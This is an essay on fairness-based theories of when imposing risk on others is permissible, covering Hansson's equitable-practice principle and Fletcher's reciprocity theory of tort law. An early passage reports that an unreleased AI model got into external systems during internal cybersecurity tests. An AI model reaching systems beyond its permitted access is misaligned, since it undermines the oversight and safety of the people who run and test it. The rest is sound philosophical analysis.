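# Fairness-based theories of when it is permissible to impose risk on others

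## Why any imposition of risk needs a justification

Almost everything people do exposes someone else to some danger. Drivers can hit pedestrians, a kitchen fire can spread next door, and factory fumes drift over houses whose owners never buy the factory's products. The ethics of risk is the study of which of these exposures are morally permissible. Defenders of fairness-based theories hold, roughly, that one person may expose another to danger when the exposure is part of a shared pattern of risk-taking that leaves the exposed person better off and is fair to her.

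A driver out for pleasure passes a pedestrian on a country road. Although she is sober and keeps to the speed limit, there is a small chance that a tyre will burst and the car will kill him. He gets nothing from her trip, and nobody asked him whether he minded. Still, hardly anyone would say that she does wrong.

Companies that train powerful AI models can also impose risk on others. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. An unreleased model had got into external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, a researcher left Anthropic, a rival developer, warning that such companies are "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction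 from AI above 10 percent. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports both remarks. There is no agreed threshold for judging whether such a risk is acceptable, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists defining criteria for acceptable risk from the most capable models as an open problem.

The driver's obvious excuse is that her risk is tiny. Nobody can confidently say that about the company's risk, but the company has the obvious excuse that the benefits could be enormous, unlike those of a country drive. A theory of permissible risk has to cover both cases.

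### What it is to impose a risk

The word "risk" has several meanings, which *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), illustrates with smoking. Lung cancer is a risk of smoking in that it is an unwanted event that may or may not occur. When people say that a smoker's risk of dying early is as high as 50 percent, they mean a probability. Professional risk analysts usually mean an expected value, which is the probability of the event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be. If deaths are the measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills fifty people has an expected value of 0.05 deaths.

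A risk imposition is an act or activity that raises the chance of harm to someone other than the agent, even if nobody knows by how much. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, counts any realistic possibility of harm as a risk, whether or not it can be quantified. There is good reason to follow him, since a figure for the particular case may not be available. Burri (2022) points out in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* that even the owner of a "dangerous" dog can find at best an average for dog walkers in general, not a figure for this dog on this street. For a new kind of AI model, there is no long record from which to calculate even an average.

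Imposing a risk of harm on someone needs a justification even if the harm never comes. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes a man who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping person's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper wakes later, unhurt and unaware of what happened. The man has still wronged the sleeper, and no amount of amusement on the man's part could excuse it.

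Philosophers disagree about why imposing a risk needs a justification. Claire Finkelstein holds that exposure to a risk is itself a harm. Stephen Perry, whose argument Steigleder sets out, had argued some years earlier that it is not, because risk figures reflect ignorance. Suppose a workplace toxin makes a quarter of the exposed men ill. Some of the men have a constitution that makes them susceptible and the others do not, so no man suffers a 25 percent risk as an additional harm. Yet Perry too thinks that imposing a risk can infringe a right, because people's interest in staying unharmed brings with it a further interest in the security of the first. Such a right can therefore exist whether or not risk is itself a harm.

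Hansson proposes a right not to be exposed, through the actions of others, to a risk of damage to one's health or property. He takes this right to be defeasible, meaning it holds by default but gives way when specified conditions are met. In a note he adds that these conditions override the right and need not cancel it. Unlike a cancelled right, an overridden right still counts, and whoever overrides it may owe something in return, such as compensation or an effort to reduce the danger.

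We can also judge how a person fares either ex ante, by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by how they end up. The sleeper fared badly ex ante but well ex post. An example from Hansson shows why permissibility cannot depend on results alone. An engineer sends a very heavy load over a bridge without reinforcing it, which leaves a 50 percent chance that it will collapse. The bridge holds. Someone who judged only by results would have to call her decision right, and could not advise the next engineer until the outcome was known. Burri accordingly makes permissibility depend on the evidence an agent has when she acts.

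### Permitting, stopping and paying

People often confuse three questions about a risky act: whether it is permissible, whether someone should stop it, and whether anyone must compensate its victims.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the political philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished being harmed from being put at risk when he listed what a society might do about an action that could infringe someone's rights. It might forbid the action and punish it even when no harm results. It might allow the action provided that the agent compensates the people harmed, or provided that the agent compensates everyone put at risk, whether or not they were harmed.

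Russian roulette is wrong, a bystander may use force to prevent it, and the state may punish it. Smith treats the legitimacy of force and punishment as defeasible evidence that an act infringes a right. But Russian roulette is a poor guide to other cases, where these judgments diverge. Endörfer, writing about highly beneficial activities that carry some danger, thinks outright prohibition is often indefensible and expects compensation for the resulting harms to be a large part of any compromise.

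The law of accidents makes the same distinction. Under negligence liability, a person pays for harm she causes only if she failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability she pays even if she was careful. Suppose the careful driver's tyre bursts and she injures the pedestrian. He pays his own medical bills under a negligence rule and she pays them under a strict one, but neither rule implies that she should have stayed at home.

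Taking care does not guarantee that imposing a risk is permissible. James Lenman, whom Burri quotes, imagines a man whose Sunday hobby is setting off small explosions in his kitchen. He is as careful as anyone could wish, but he still acts wrongly in imposing a one-in-ten risk of death on his neighbours. A man out for a country drive gets about as much pleasure while imposing a risk of one in a million.

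OpenAI has promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how AI development should slow or stop. A rule of that sort would settle when to halt a training run, but not whether the company was entitled to begin it or who would pay for an accident. The limits of compensation also matter more for AI than for driving, since nobody would be left to receive it after human extinction.

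### Adding up expected harms and benefits

On the simplest test, imposing a risk is permissible if the total expected benefits outweigh the total expected harms. Hansson takes this to be the dominant approach in risk analysis, and there is an argument for it. If compulsory seat belts reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred people a year will live who would otherwise have died, because accidents are numerous enough for chance to even out. The argument is weaker for rare events, and chance would not even out for a nuclear war, however many decisions were grouped together. Hansson's more basic objection is that the test doesn't take into account who bears the risk.

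He imagines a serious gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. Only one repairman on hand can fix it. If the manager sends him in, he will fix the leak but then face a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion. If the manager releases the gas outdoors instead, the repairman runs no particular risk, but each of 10,000 people near the plant faces a 0.001 probability of dying from the fumes. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the manager sends the repairman and 10 if the manager releases the gas.

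Sending the repairman leads to far fewer expected deaths. If he is not sent and the neighbours' risks are independent, the chance that all 10,000 survive is about 1 in 22,000. Still, some people would hesitate to send him. One identifiable man would bear a risk 900 times greater than the risk to any neighbour, and he would very probably die so that each of them could avoid one chance in a thousand. Hansson claims only that a rational decision-maker may decline to minimise expected deaths here, so as not to treat one person unfairly and infringe his rights, not that she must. Many people would still send the repairman, because keeping him back means about nine more expected deaths.

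The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), also by Hansson, gives a case where the numbers are closer. Either one person faces a 0.9 probability of death, or a hundred people each face a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1 respectively. Minimizing expected deaths still requires exposing the one person, but the gain is now a tenth of an expected death, and the hesitation is much easier to share.

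Everyday cases have the same structure without the emergency. A polluting industry in Sweden may bring the whole population economic gains that exceed the total damage to health, while the people who live beside the plant bear all of that damage and receive a much smaller share of the gains. Someone who only adds up totals would not count this uneven distribution as grounds for complaint.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, can reply that if it is bad for one person to carry so much of a danger, she can give that badness a value and count it as a penalty in the total. In the closer case, any penalty greater than a tenth of a death favours spreading the risk. In the gas leak, the penalty would have to exceed 9.1 deaths, which may be why the two cases feel so different. As Hansson grants in the encyclopedia entry, she can also remain a utilitarian and stop ranking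 uncertain prospects by expected value.

A utilitarian can include a penalty for unfairness in her calculation, but she cannot set its size without a view about which distributions of risk are unfair and to whom. She therefore needs a theory of fairness as much as her critics do.

### A right that never gives way

An absolute right against being exposed to risk, which the repairman's complaint might lead someone to accept, would forbid too much. In Smith's example, a man makes toast, and there is some chance, perhaps one in billions, that his toaster starts a fire that kills his neighbour. The neighbour surely has no right that he refrain from making toast. An absolute right would also forbid driving and the use of nearly all modern technology.

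Nozick could not find a workable threshold for the view, natural as it seems, that people have a right only against risks above a certain size. He considered a probability cutoff that falls as the harm gets worse, which amounts to a single limit on expected harm. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, so no harm that is certain to occur is too small to count. If the limit is set at the smallest certain harm that violates a right, it is a penny or less.

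Suppose, for illustration, that a death counts as a loss of $10 million. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone then has an expected harm of one cent. Lenman's country drive, with a one-in-a-million chance, has an expected harm of $10, a thousand times the limit. A theorist who raises the limit to allow the drive must explain why a $10 risk is innocent when a one-cent theft is not. Hansson accepts that a moral theory can treat a small chance of a large harm differently from a small harm, but he sees no way to derive a limit from rights themselves, so it would have to come from outside the theory.

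Thresholds also give strange results. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000. Someone picks a revolver at random from 100,000 six-shooters, only one of which holds a single bullet, and fires it at a stranger's head. The risk is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but Smith is surely right that firing the gun is wrong. Or suppose a man can dump a toxic chemical either in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand risk to his only neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million risk to each of a million people downstream. Under this threshold, he may use the river but not the pond, even though the chance that someone downstream is harmed is above 60 percent.

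David McCarthy, from whom Smith takes the chemical case, drops the threshold and accepts that every risk imposition infringes a right, but he denies that every infringement is wrong. For example, a person who suddenly falls ill may take a life-saving drug from someone else's stock if there is no time to ask, even though she infringes the owner's right. Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override. Saving a life may be enough to override a right, but wanting toast is a much weaker reason. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, is more pessimistic and thinks the problem seems to rule out any right against risk unless someone supplies an adequate threshold.

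Smith's objection has force if the toast alone has to outweigh the neighbour's right. It has less force if the right is overridden by a general permission to use toasters, which the neighbour also enjoys.

### Everyone's actual consent

Consent can make a risk permissible, as when a patient agrees to surgery, but requiring it for every risk is impractical. If a driver needs the actual consent of everyone she endangers, each resident of the town can veto her trip. She can also veto their burning coal for heat, since the smoke adds to the risks to her health. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". Often there is also no practical way to identify the people whose consent is needed. Nozick observes that an agent may know that her act will harm someone but be unable to find out whom, or able to find out only through a survey that costs more than the act is worth.

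Contract theorists usually replace actual consent with the agreement people would reach under suitable conditions. This removes the veto that actual consent gives each person, but they must still work out the terms of the agreement.

Nozick suspected that it was a mistake to start with a continuous scale of probabilities and look for a threshold of permissible risk, because any threshold would be arbitrary. He suggested in a footnote that a better theory might start from considerations "perpendicular" to probability, and might therefore forbid one act while permitting another with a higher expected harm. He added that no satisfactory theory of that kind existed. Defenders of fairness theories try to provide one. They consider whether the person exposed to a risk may impose similar risks in return, and what she gains from the arrangement that endangers her. They are trying to solve what Hansson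 calls the exemption problem: if each person has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, what overrides it?

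## Hansson's principle: an equitable practice that works to each person's advantage

Hansson works towards an answer to the exemption problem by proposing a rule for when people may expose someone to risk, looking for a case that the rule gets wrong, and revising the rule to handle that case. He revises it four times and calls the fifth version preliminary.

### From anyone's benefit to a fair share

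Rule 1 is that nobody should expose a person to a risk unless the benefits outweigh it, no matter who receives them. A company may therefore pollute a village as long as customers elsewhere gain more than the villagers lose. Rule 2 requires that the benefits to the exposed person herself outweigh the risk. That protects the villagers, but it also bans almost all traffic, because a stranger's car trip doesn't benefit the people he drives past.

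*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, calls these the collectivist and individualist principles and suggests that the conflict between them may be the field's most important foundational problem. The collectivist principle, taken to extremes, leads to neglect of individual rights, while the individualist principle lets a minority block social progress.

Hansson responds by considering what the exposed person gains from a whole system of risk-taking, rather than from each separate exposure. Rule 3 keeps the permission in rule 2 and adds that people may also expose someone to a risk if several people bear the same risk under a common system and her benefits from that system outweigh the risk to her. She still gains nothing from the stranger's trip, but she benefits from the general permission that lets them drive past each other.

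Rule 3 only covers systems in which everyone bears the same risk. In Hansson's words, it lets people exchange "apples for apples, but not apples for pears", yet a modern economy depends on people exchanging different risks. A woman may breathe the fumes of a factory whose products she never buys, and buy the products of another factory that pollutes somebody else's air. Under Rule 4, which covers her too, nobody should expose a person to a risk unless the exposure is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Such a system is a practice, meaning a rule-governed pattern of activity in which many people impose and bear risks.

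Rule 4 is not enough, because a practice can benefit everybody and still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which an upper class of workers leads a protected life and a lower class does the dangerous jobs. The upper class gains a great deal, while the lower class is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that life outside society is worth 10 to anyone, and that life inside, after allowing for the risks, is worth 100 to each member of the upper class and 11 to each member of the lower. Everyone gains, so rule 4 permits the arrangement, even if the upper class could pay for safety equipment that would change the figures to 90 and 30.

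Rule 5 therefore requires an *equitable* social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. She can demand a fair share of the advantages, not just some advantage. The rule does not require equal risks. If the people in dangerous jobs earned much more and retired much earlier, the practice might be equitable even though their work stayed more dangerous.

Hansson's wordings of the principle differ in logical strength. The condition is necessary in rule 5, where nobody should expose a person to a risk *unless* it holds, but sufficient in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he writes that an exposure can be regarded as acceptable *if* it holds. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that give pathogens new or stronger abilities, quotes another version with "if" and inserts "and only if" in brackets.

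The derivation needs the rules to state both necessary and sufficient conditions for imposing a risk. Rule 2 bans traffic only if a benefit to the exposed person is necessary, and the two-class society counts against rule 4 only if satisfying the rule is sufficient. But requiring a benefit makes emergencies difficult to handle. Suppose firefighters can save a town only by burning a strip of forest, which slightly endangers a hermit who uses nothing the town produces. Under this requirement, they may light the fire only if the hermit belongs to some practice that benefits her, perhaps because the same brigade would come to save her cabin.

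### Justifying the exposure of Ms Smith

Hansson contrasts rule 5 with the standard rule of risk analysis, which weighs total expected benefits against total expected harms. The standard rule adds a method of measurement to rule 1.

The standard rule and rule 5 can disagree in either direction. Polluting the village satisfies the standard rule but breaks rule 5. If a pleasure drive has an expected harm of $10 and the driver's enjoyment is worth $6, the trip by itself fails the standard rule. Rule 5 may still allow it, because the permission to drive can benefit everyone even if some trips are not worth their risk. A risk analyst can resolve the disagreement about the drive by assessing the permission instead of the single trip, but the two rules would still disagree about the village.

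Hansson describes the difference as a change in the standard of proof. The standard rule requires sufficient reasons for accepting a risk as such, while rule 5 requires sufficient reasons for accepting that a particular person, Ms Smith, is exposed to it. A company that wants to pollute her street could satisfy the standard rule by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks across the country. Under rule 5, it would also have to show what she gains from the practice to which the factory belongs, and that her share is fair. Nobody can do this individually for 10,000 neighbours, so in practice an analyst would have to group people by what they risk and what they gain. The group averages could then hide an unusual vulnerability, such as one person's severe asthma.

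Who has to give reasons also matters when the evidence is thin. Hansson describes a hypothetical chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 exposed people from 10 to 10.5 percent. Five more people fall ill, but nobody can tell this increase from random variation. As a rule of thumb, he writes, epidemiologists can reliably detect an increase only if it adds about a tenth or more to the existing risk. For a disease that kills one person in ten, a chemical that kills one in a hundred may therefore go unnoticed. Ms Smith would lose if she had to prove that she was in danger, but if the company has to justify exposing her, it cannot do so merely by observing that no study has found harm.

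Hansson wants policymakers to be able to act on relevant evidence that falls short of full scientific proof, with scientists judging how good that evidence is. He doesn't demand proof of safety, a requirement that would stop nearly everything new.

### The fuller principle

Hansson expanded the principle in "Fair Exchanges of Risk", a chapter of *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). In this version, the exposure has to be part of a persistently justice-seeking social practice of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. She has to actually accept the practice by making use of its advantages. She must also have as much influence over her exposure as every similarly exposed person can have without loss of the benefits that justify the exposure.

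The later wording replaces "equitable" with "persistently seeks justice", which is more workable. Read strictly, rule 5 would condemn most existing practices, since few are fully fair. It could even hurt the people it is meant to protect. If nobody can quickly find a fairer arrangement for the two-class society, shutting the dangerous workplaces drops the lower class from 11 back to 10. The later wording lets the work continue while people make the practice fairer.

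A practice can seek justice for decades without getting any closer to it. Owners who set up a safety committee that meets every year and changes nothing are not persistently seeking justice in any serious sense. Presumably the test is whether the lower class's position improves, but the principle includes no standard for how fast it must improve.

The equal-influence condition requires that people exposed to a risk have equal influence over it, and as much as everyone in their position could have without destroying the benefits that make the risk worthwhile. If it required only equality, a company could satisfy it by ignoring all its neighbours equally. The need to preserve the benefits also explains why nobody gets a veto. If each resident could close the power station, all of them would soon be without electricity. The neighbours could, however, elect members of a safety board or have a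 say in the hours of operation.

Someone still has to judge how much influence is compatible with keeping the benefits, and a plant's operator will usually set that amount lower than the plant's neighbours would. If the operator decides, the condition gives the neighbours very little.

### Obligations that remain

Suppose a factory meets all these requirements and is therefore permitted to pollute Ms Smith's street. Hansson and Peterson's *Rights, risks, and residual obligations* (2001) discusses what the company still owes her. A residual obligation is a duty that remains after someone has permissibly overridden a right. Hansson and Peterson list duties of compensation, communication, improvement and research, and a duty to take an appropriate attitude.

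For the factory, this could mean paying for illnesses that the fumes cause, telling the neighbours what comes out of the chimney, fitting better filters when they become available, and funding research into unknown effects. An appropriate attitude is harder to specify. At the least, the managers should not dismiss Ms Smith's exposure because the company had permission.

Compensation can play two roles in the theory. If the factory's neighbours would be worse off without an annual payment, that payment is part of what makes the exposure permissible, and a company that withholds it may not pollute the street. If the practice is already fair and Ms Smith falls ill anyway, the company has a residual obligation to pay her medical bills. Refusing would wrong her, but it would not follow that running the factory was wrong from the start.

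Peterson and Hansson (2004), in *On the application of rights-based moral theories to siting controversies*, use the same types of obligation to analyse disputes about where to build industrial plants. They claim that residual obligations overcome the conflict between neighbours and industry "at least in part". The qualification is appropriate, since information about a plant's emissions will hardly satisfy a neighbour who thinks the plant should not be there at all.

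### Who decides, who gains and who is exposed

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), Hansson proposes a three-step method for preparing policy decisions. First, the analyst identifies the people concerned and sorts them into three roles: those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can have several roles, so there are seven possible combinations. Second, the analyst looks for ethically problematic combinations. Third, the analyst deliberates more closely, weighing risks and benefits for each individual and examining their distribution, people's rights and who has power over whom.

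In an earlier model, Hermansson and Hansson used the same three roles and asked seven questions about them. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, which applies the model to nuclear power, lists these questions. Three are about gains: how far the exposed people benefit, whether the distribution is fair, and whether redistribution or compensation could make it less unfair. Three are about the decision: how far the exposed people make it, whether they have all the relevant information, and whether some of them cannot be informed or included. The last is whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure.

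*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) warns that these questions can be hard to apply to automated vehicles, where the roles shift and overlap. A passenger benefits from the trip and may die in a crash. She chose to get in but did not choose how closely the car follows the lorry in front.

Two combinations of roles are especially worrying. People who decide on a risk and benefit from it without being exposed have an incentive to take risks with other people's safety, while those who are only exposed get nothing in return and cannot change the risk. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) looks for both combinations in 129 projects that process transactions more cheaply outside the Ethereum blockchain. In 111 of the projects (86 percent), the operators could change the underlying code instantly, leaving users no time to withdraw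 their money first. The operators make these decisions and collect fees, while the users could lose their funds.

That figure describes what operators could do. Most of the 32 incidents the researchers recorded were disruptions of the service that orders transactions, and few involved sudden code changes. Users also gain from lower fees, so most of them do more than bear risk. But as Ishmaev and colleagues point out, someone who saves a little on a single transaction while risking all the money she moved is not much better off than someone who gains nothing. An analyst therefore needs to know how much each person gains and risks, not only which roles she has.

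*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) adopts the working assumption that deploying a system would be unethical if developers cannot eliminate the problematic combinations of roles. Hansson treats such a combination as a reason for further deliberation, which seems the better approach. A surgeon, for example, decides to operate, earns a fee and bears none of the patient's risk. The operation is acceptable because the patient stands to gain and has agreed to it, and neither fact can be learned from the surgeon's roles alone.

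### Whether "equitable" is too vague

Hansson's principle depends heavily on the word "equitable", which he does not define. He gives it some content in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he suggests that an equitable system can be required to have mechanisms that eliminate or compensate for social inequalities caused by disease and disability. Such a requirement would not help villagers who are healthy but poor. Steigleder complained in 2012 that work on which risks are compatible with people's rights had not got beyond philosophical sketches, and rule 5 still needs to be specified in several respects, as its author admits.

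The gap can change the verdict. Suppose the polluted village gains slightly from the national economy, everyone in it has a decent standard of living, and the residents bought their houses cheaply because of the fumes. An egalitarian may object that they gain far less than people elsewhere. Someone who thinks justice requires only a decent minimum for everyone has no objection, and a libertarian may say that the low price of the houses leaves the residents with no complaint. Yet all three can accept rule 5. According to *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, Hermansson and Hansson grant that what counts as a fair distribution of risk depends on the moral account one chooses.

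Hansson's principle requires a theory of justice that it cannot supply. This is awkward for him, because he objects to probability thresholds partly because they cannot be derived from a theory of rights. But he has a good reply: people need a theory of justice anyway, to settle questions about taxes and schools, and such a theory includes reasons for its conclusions, while a cutoff of one in 500,000 is set without any.

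*Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, which deals with risk in public health, finds that despite their disagreements, most accounts of justice in that field require that people have their basic needs met, including housing, nutritious food, water and healthcare. On most accounts, then, a practice that endangers people and leaves them without these things is unfair. The principle can therefore settle the worst cases without a complete definition, but not the case of the village, where people have enough and still get much less than others.

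### Whether using a practice means accepting it

Under Hansson's later principle, a person counts as accepting a practice when she uses its advantages. But people use many things they would reject if they had a choice. Ms Smith, for example, may buy electricity from the coal plant that pollutes her air because no other company serves her street.

Nozick argued that benefiting from a practice does not by itself oblige a person to contribute to it. In his example, some neighbours set up a public-address system, and each spends a day playing records and telling stories over it. One resident sometimes opens his window to listen and enjoys it. Nozick thinks this resident does not have to give up a day to entertain the others when his turn comes. Under Hansson's principle, Ms Smith only has to put up with a risk and doesn't have to do any work, but she might reasonably consider a lifetime of soot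 a greater burden than a day of playing records.

A defender could count use as acceptance only when a person can refuse the advantages without unreasonable hardship. That is closer to what acceptance normally means, but Ms Smith would then not have accepted the power plant, and most people who depend on a single electricity grid or water supply would not have accepted theirs. Much of what a modern society needs would fail this test.

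Alternatively, the defender can say that use shows only that Ms Smith takes part in the practice, not that she consents, and that exposing her is justified because she gains, gets a fair share and has a say. But the acceptance requirement then makes a difference only to someone who refuses advantages that are really on offer, and it gives that person a veto over everybody else's electricity. Such people may hardly exist, since even someone who lives by candlelight buys bread from a baker with an electric oven. If so, nearly everyone counts as accepting nearly every practice, and the requirement protects almost nobody.

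The second reply is still better. It relies on the equal-influence condition to protect people who cannot opt out, and it does not require us to pretend that Ms Smith has agreed to anything.

### The separate conditions

Hansson's principle contains five conditions:

1. The exposure belongs to a practice of risk-taking.
2. The practice leaves each exposed person better off, and not only the group in total. This is the individual-advantage condition.
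3. Each exposed person receives an equitable part of what the practice yields or, in the later version, the practice persistently seeks justice. The demand for an equitable part is the fair-share condition.
4. The exposed person accepts the practice by using its advantages.
5. She has a comparable say over the risks she bears, which is the equal-influence condition.

Hansson's principle does not require people to impose the same risk on each other. Rule 3 did, but rule 4 dropped that requirement so that people could exchange different kinds of risks and benefits. Someone who imposes little risk on others may therefore have to bear a lot of it, provided that she is rewarded enough and has a say.

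## Reciprocal and nonreciprocal risk in Fletcher's theory of tort law

In the legal scholar George Fletcher's theory, which predates Hansson's, the main question is whether the exposed person imposes a similar risk in return. Fletcher was writing about tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, so his theory is primarily about who pays for an accident.

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that an injured person is entitled to compensation if the defendant exposed her to a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from any that she imposed on him. He called such risks nonreciprocal. If two people expose each other to roughly the same degree of risk, their risks are reciprocal, and whoever gets hurt bears her own loss. Fletcher called this view the paradigm of reciprocity.

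In Fletcher's examples, a risk need only be greater or different for the victim to recover, although the "and" in his principle suggests that it must be both. He counts a careless driver's risk as nonreciprocal even though she imposes the same kind of risk as other drivers, only more of it.

### The reservoir, the ship and the aeroplane

Fletcher built the theory on two old cases in which a court made someone pay although he had done nothing unreasonable. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s, a landowner had water pumped into a new reservoir, and the water broke through an abandoned shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The courts made the landowner pay, although he was legally entitled to build a reservoir and was not legally responsible for his contractors' negligence.

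One judge reasoned that the landowner had brought onto his land something that would do mischief if it escaped. Fletcher points out that the same is true of water in a pipe or fire in a fireplace. Another judge called the reservoir a "non-natural" use of the land, which Fletcher thinks is closer to the right explanation. A reservoir was out of place in mining country, and it exposed the miners to a danger with no equivalent in their own way of life.

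In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm, and the ship battered the dock. Putting to sea would have been foolhardy, and the court agreed that he had acted reasonably, but it still upheld a $500 award to the dock's owner. The ship had endangered the dock without facing a comparable danger from it.

Fletcher then considers versions of these cases in which the landowner builds his reservoir in textile country, among other people's mills, dams and reservoirs, or two sailors tie their ships to the same buoy. In both, each party would expose the other to a risk, of flooding in the first and of battering in the second, so Fletcher thinks strict liability would no longer apply.

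If two mill owners each have a reservoir with a 1 percent chance every year of doing $100,000 of damage to the other's mill, each expects to lose $1,000 a year without strict liability. Under strict liability, each is compensated for that loss but expects to pay $1,000 a year for the damage his own reservoir does. On average, the rule leaves both as well off as before, apart from legal costs. If only one of them has a reservoir, the rule moves the whole expected loss from the person exposed to the risk to the reservoir's owner.

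Aircraft create both nonreciprocal and reciprocal risks. A plane can fall on a house, but the people in the house pose no danger to the plane, so under Fletcher's theory its owner should pay for damage on the ground even if the pilot was careful. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other equally, so a pilot should pay for a collision only if she or the owner was negligent. When Fletcher wrote, the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, made the same distinction. According to Simons's *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, the later version gives nonreciprocal risk as one rationale for strict liability but leaves open the question of ground damage.

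### Communities of risk

Fletcher uses the same idea to explain why a careful driver who hits another car usually pays nothing. People who drive, ski or play ball normally impose as much risk on each other as they bear, and he calls each such group a community of risk. A participant has to pay only if she imposes more risk than is normal for the activity. If the victim was careless too, the two excess risks cancel out and he recovers nothing.

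The communities are nested, so a risk can be reciprocal within a smaller community without being reciprocal in the larger one. Keeping a cat or dog is reciprocal in society as a whole, since most people have pets, children or friends who create some risk to the neighbours, but keeping a tiger is not. Driving is reciprocal among people who drive normally, and negligent driving might be reciprocal among people who drive negligently.

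It is less clear what to do about someone who belongs to none of these communities, such as a bedridden man who has no pets, no car and no visitors. Simons notes that a risk can be called nonreciprocal by comparison with either the risks of the victim's own activity or some background level of risk. The first comparison gives the strongest claims to the most harmless people, so a neighbor's spaniel imposes a nonreciprocal risk on the bedridden man. The second lets the majority decide how much danger he must tolerate, and he has to put up with the spaniel because it is no more dangerous than what most people accept. Fletcher saw the difficulty, and asked whether everyone in the community has to engage in crop dusting for its risks to be reciprocal, or just half.

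### An equal right to security

Fletcher modelled the principle behind these cases on the political philosopher John Rawls's first principle of justice, which gives each person the most extensive basic liberty compatible with a similar liberty for others. Fletcher's version replaces liberty with security, so that everyone has a right to the maximum security "compatible with a like security for everyone else". People must bear, without compensation, the background risks of living together, but anyone harmed by an additional risk has a claim against the person who created it.

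Fletcher's principle calls for security that is both equal and as great as possible, but people can have equal security without having as much as they could. Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, points out that speeding on California freeways may be common enough to count as reciprocal, and so not give rise to liability, even if it does more harm than good. The speeders are equally secure, but they would all be more secure if they slowed down. Fletcher's principle therefore gives them a reason to slow down, but his liability rule does not.

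Taken literally, the principle would also prohibit far too much, including driving, since people would have the greatest equal security on the roads if nobody drove. Fletcher avoids this by treating someone who takes up a riskier activity as waiving some of her own security in exchange. That is plausible for two pilots, but a homeowner under the flight path has not waived any security.

### Excuses

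Fletcher argues that even when a victim has a right to compensation, the defendant does not have to provide it if he acted under compulsion or unavoidable ignorance. In a case of compulsion, a New York cab driver jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman on the running board, although there were pedestrians nearby. The risk to them was excessive, but nobody could fairly expect him to stay. In a case of ignorance, a man honked his horn in dense fog to warn a tug that it was heading for the shore. The captain mistook the honking for a signal he had arranged with someone else, steered towards it and ran aground. The man could not have known about that arrangement.

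Excusing the cab driver's leap means only that he cannot fairly be singled out to pay, whereas justifying it would mean that he had a right to take that risk and that the next driver may do the same. The injured pedestrian still has her right when the driver is excused, and Fletcher suggests that victims like her might have priority in a social insurance scheme.

### The paradigm of reasonableness

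Fletcher contrasts reciprocity with the paradigm of reasonableness, which he thought most American courts followed. This paradigm uses the same test of adding up harms and benefits to decide who pays, so the victim recovers only if the social costs of the risk exceeded its benefits.

Suppose a company runs streetcars that occasionally jump the tracks. Better rails would mean much higher fares, so society may be better off accepting the occasional accident. If so, a pedestrian hit by a streetcar gets no compensation under the paradigm of reasonableness. Fletcher asks why the passengers should benefit at the pedestrian's expense. Under the paradigm of reciprocity, the pedestrian has a claim because he imposed no comparable risk on the company.

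The two theories often agree. If two ordinary drivers collide, neither owes the other anything under either theory, whether because they imposed similar risks on each other or because driving is useful. The theories disagree when a useful activity endangers people who don't take part in it.

In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Fletcher (1986) traced reciprocity to Kantian principles and reasonableness to utilitarian criteria, and did not expect either to prevail over the other. Thirty years after the article, he wrote in *Remembering Gary-and Tort Theory* that he had implicitly favoured reciprocity but had never believed in a synthesis that would resolve the conflict.

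### Payment without a ban

For Fletcher, a nonreciprocal risk entitles the victim to compensation, but it does not entitle her to have the activity stopped or the state to punish it. He accepts that society's interests may often require some people to bear more risk than others. A reservoir's owner, for example, may keep it where it is, provided that he pays for any flood damage it causes.

His theory therefore does not settle which risks are permissible. A nonreciprocal risk may be permissible, as the reservoir was. It may also be wrong to impose a reciprocal risk. For example, two neighbours who fire rifles over each other's gardens for fun should both stop, even though they impose equal risks and perhaps neither could sue the other for a wound.

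A theory of permissibility needs a further step, the simplest being to say that people may impose nonreciprocal risks as long as they pay for the harm. *Reasonableness and Risk* (Keating 2025) understands strict liability as a "conditional wrong" rather than a price system. On such a view, the landowner does no wrong by keeping a reservoir, but he would do wrong if it flooded the mine and he refused to pay.

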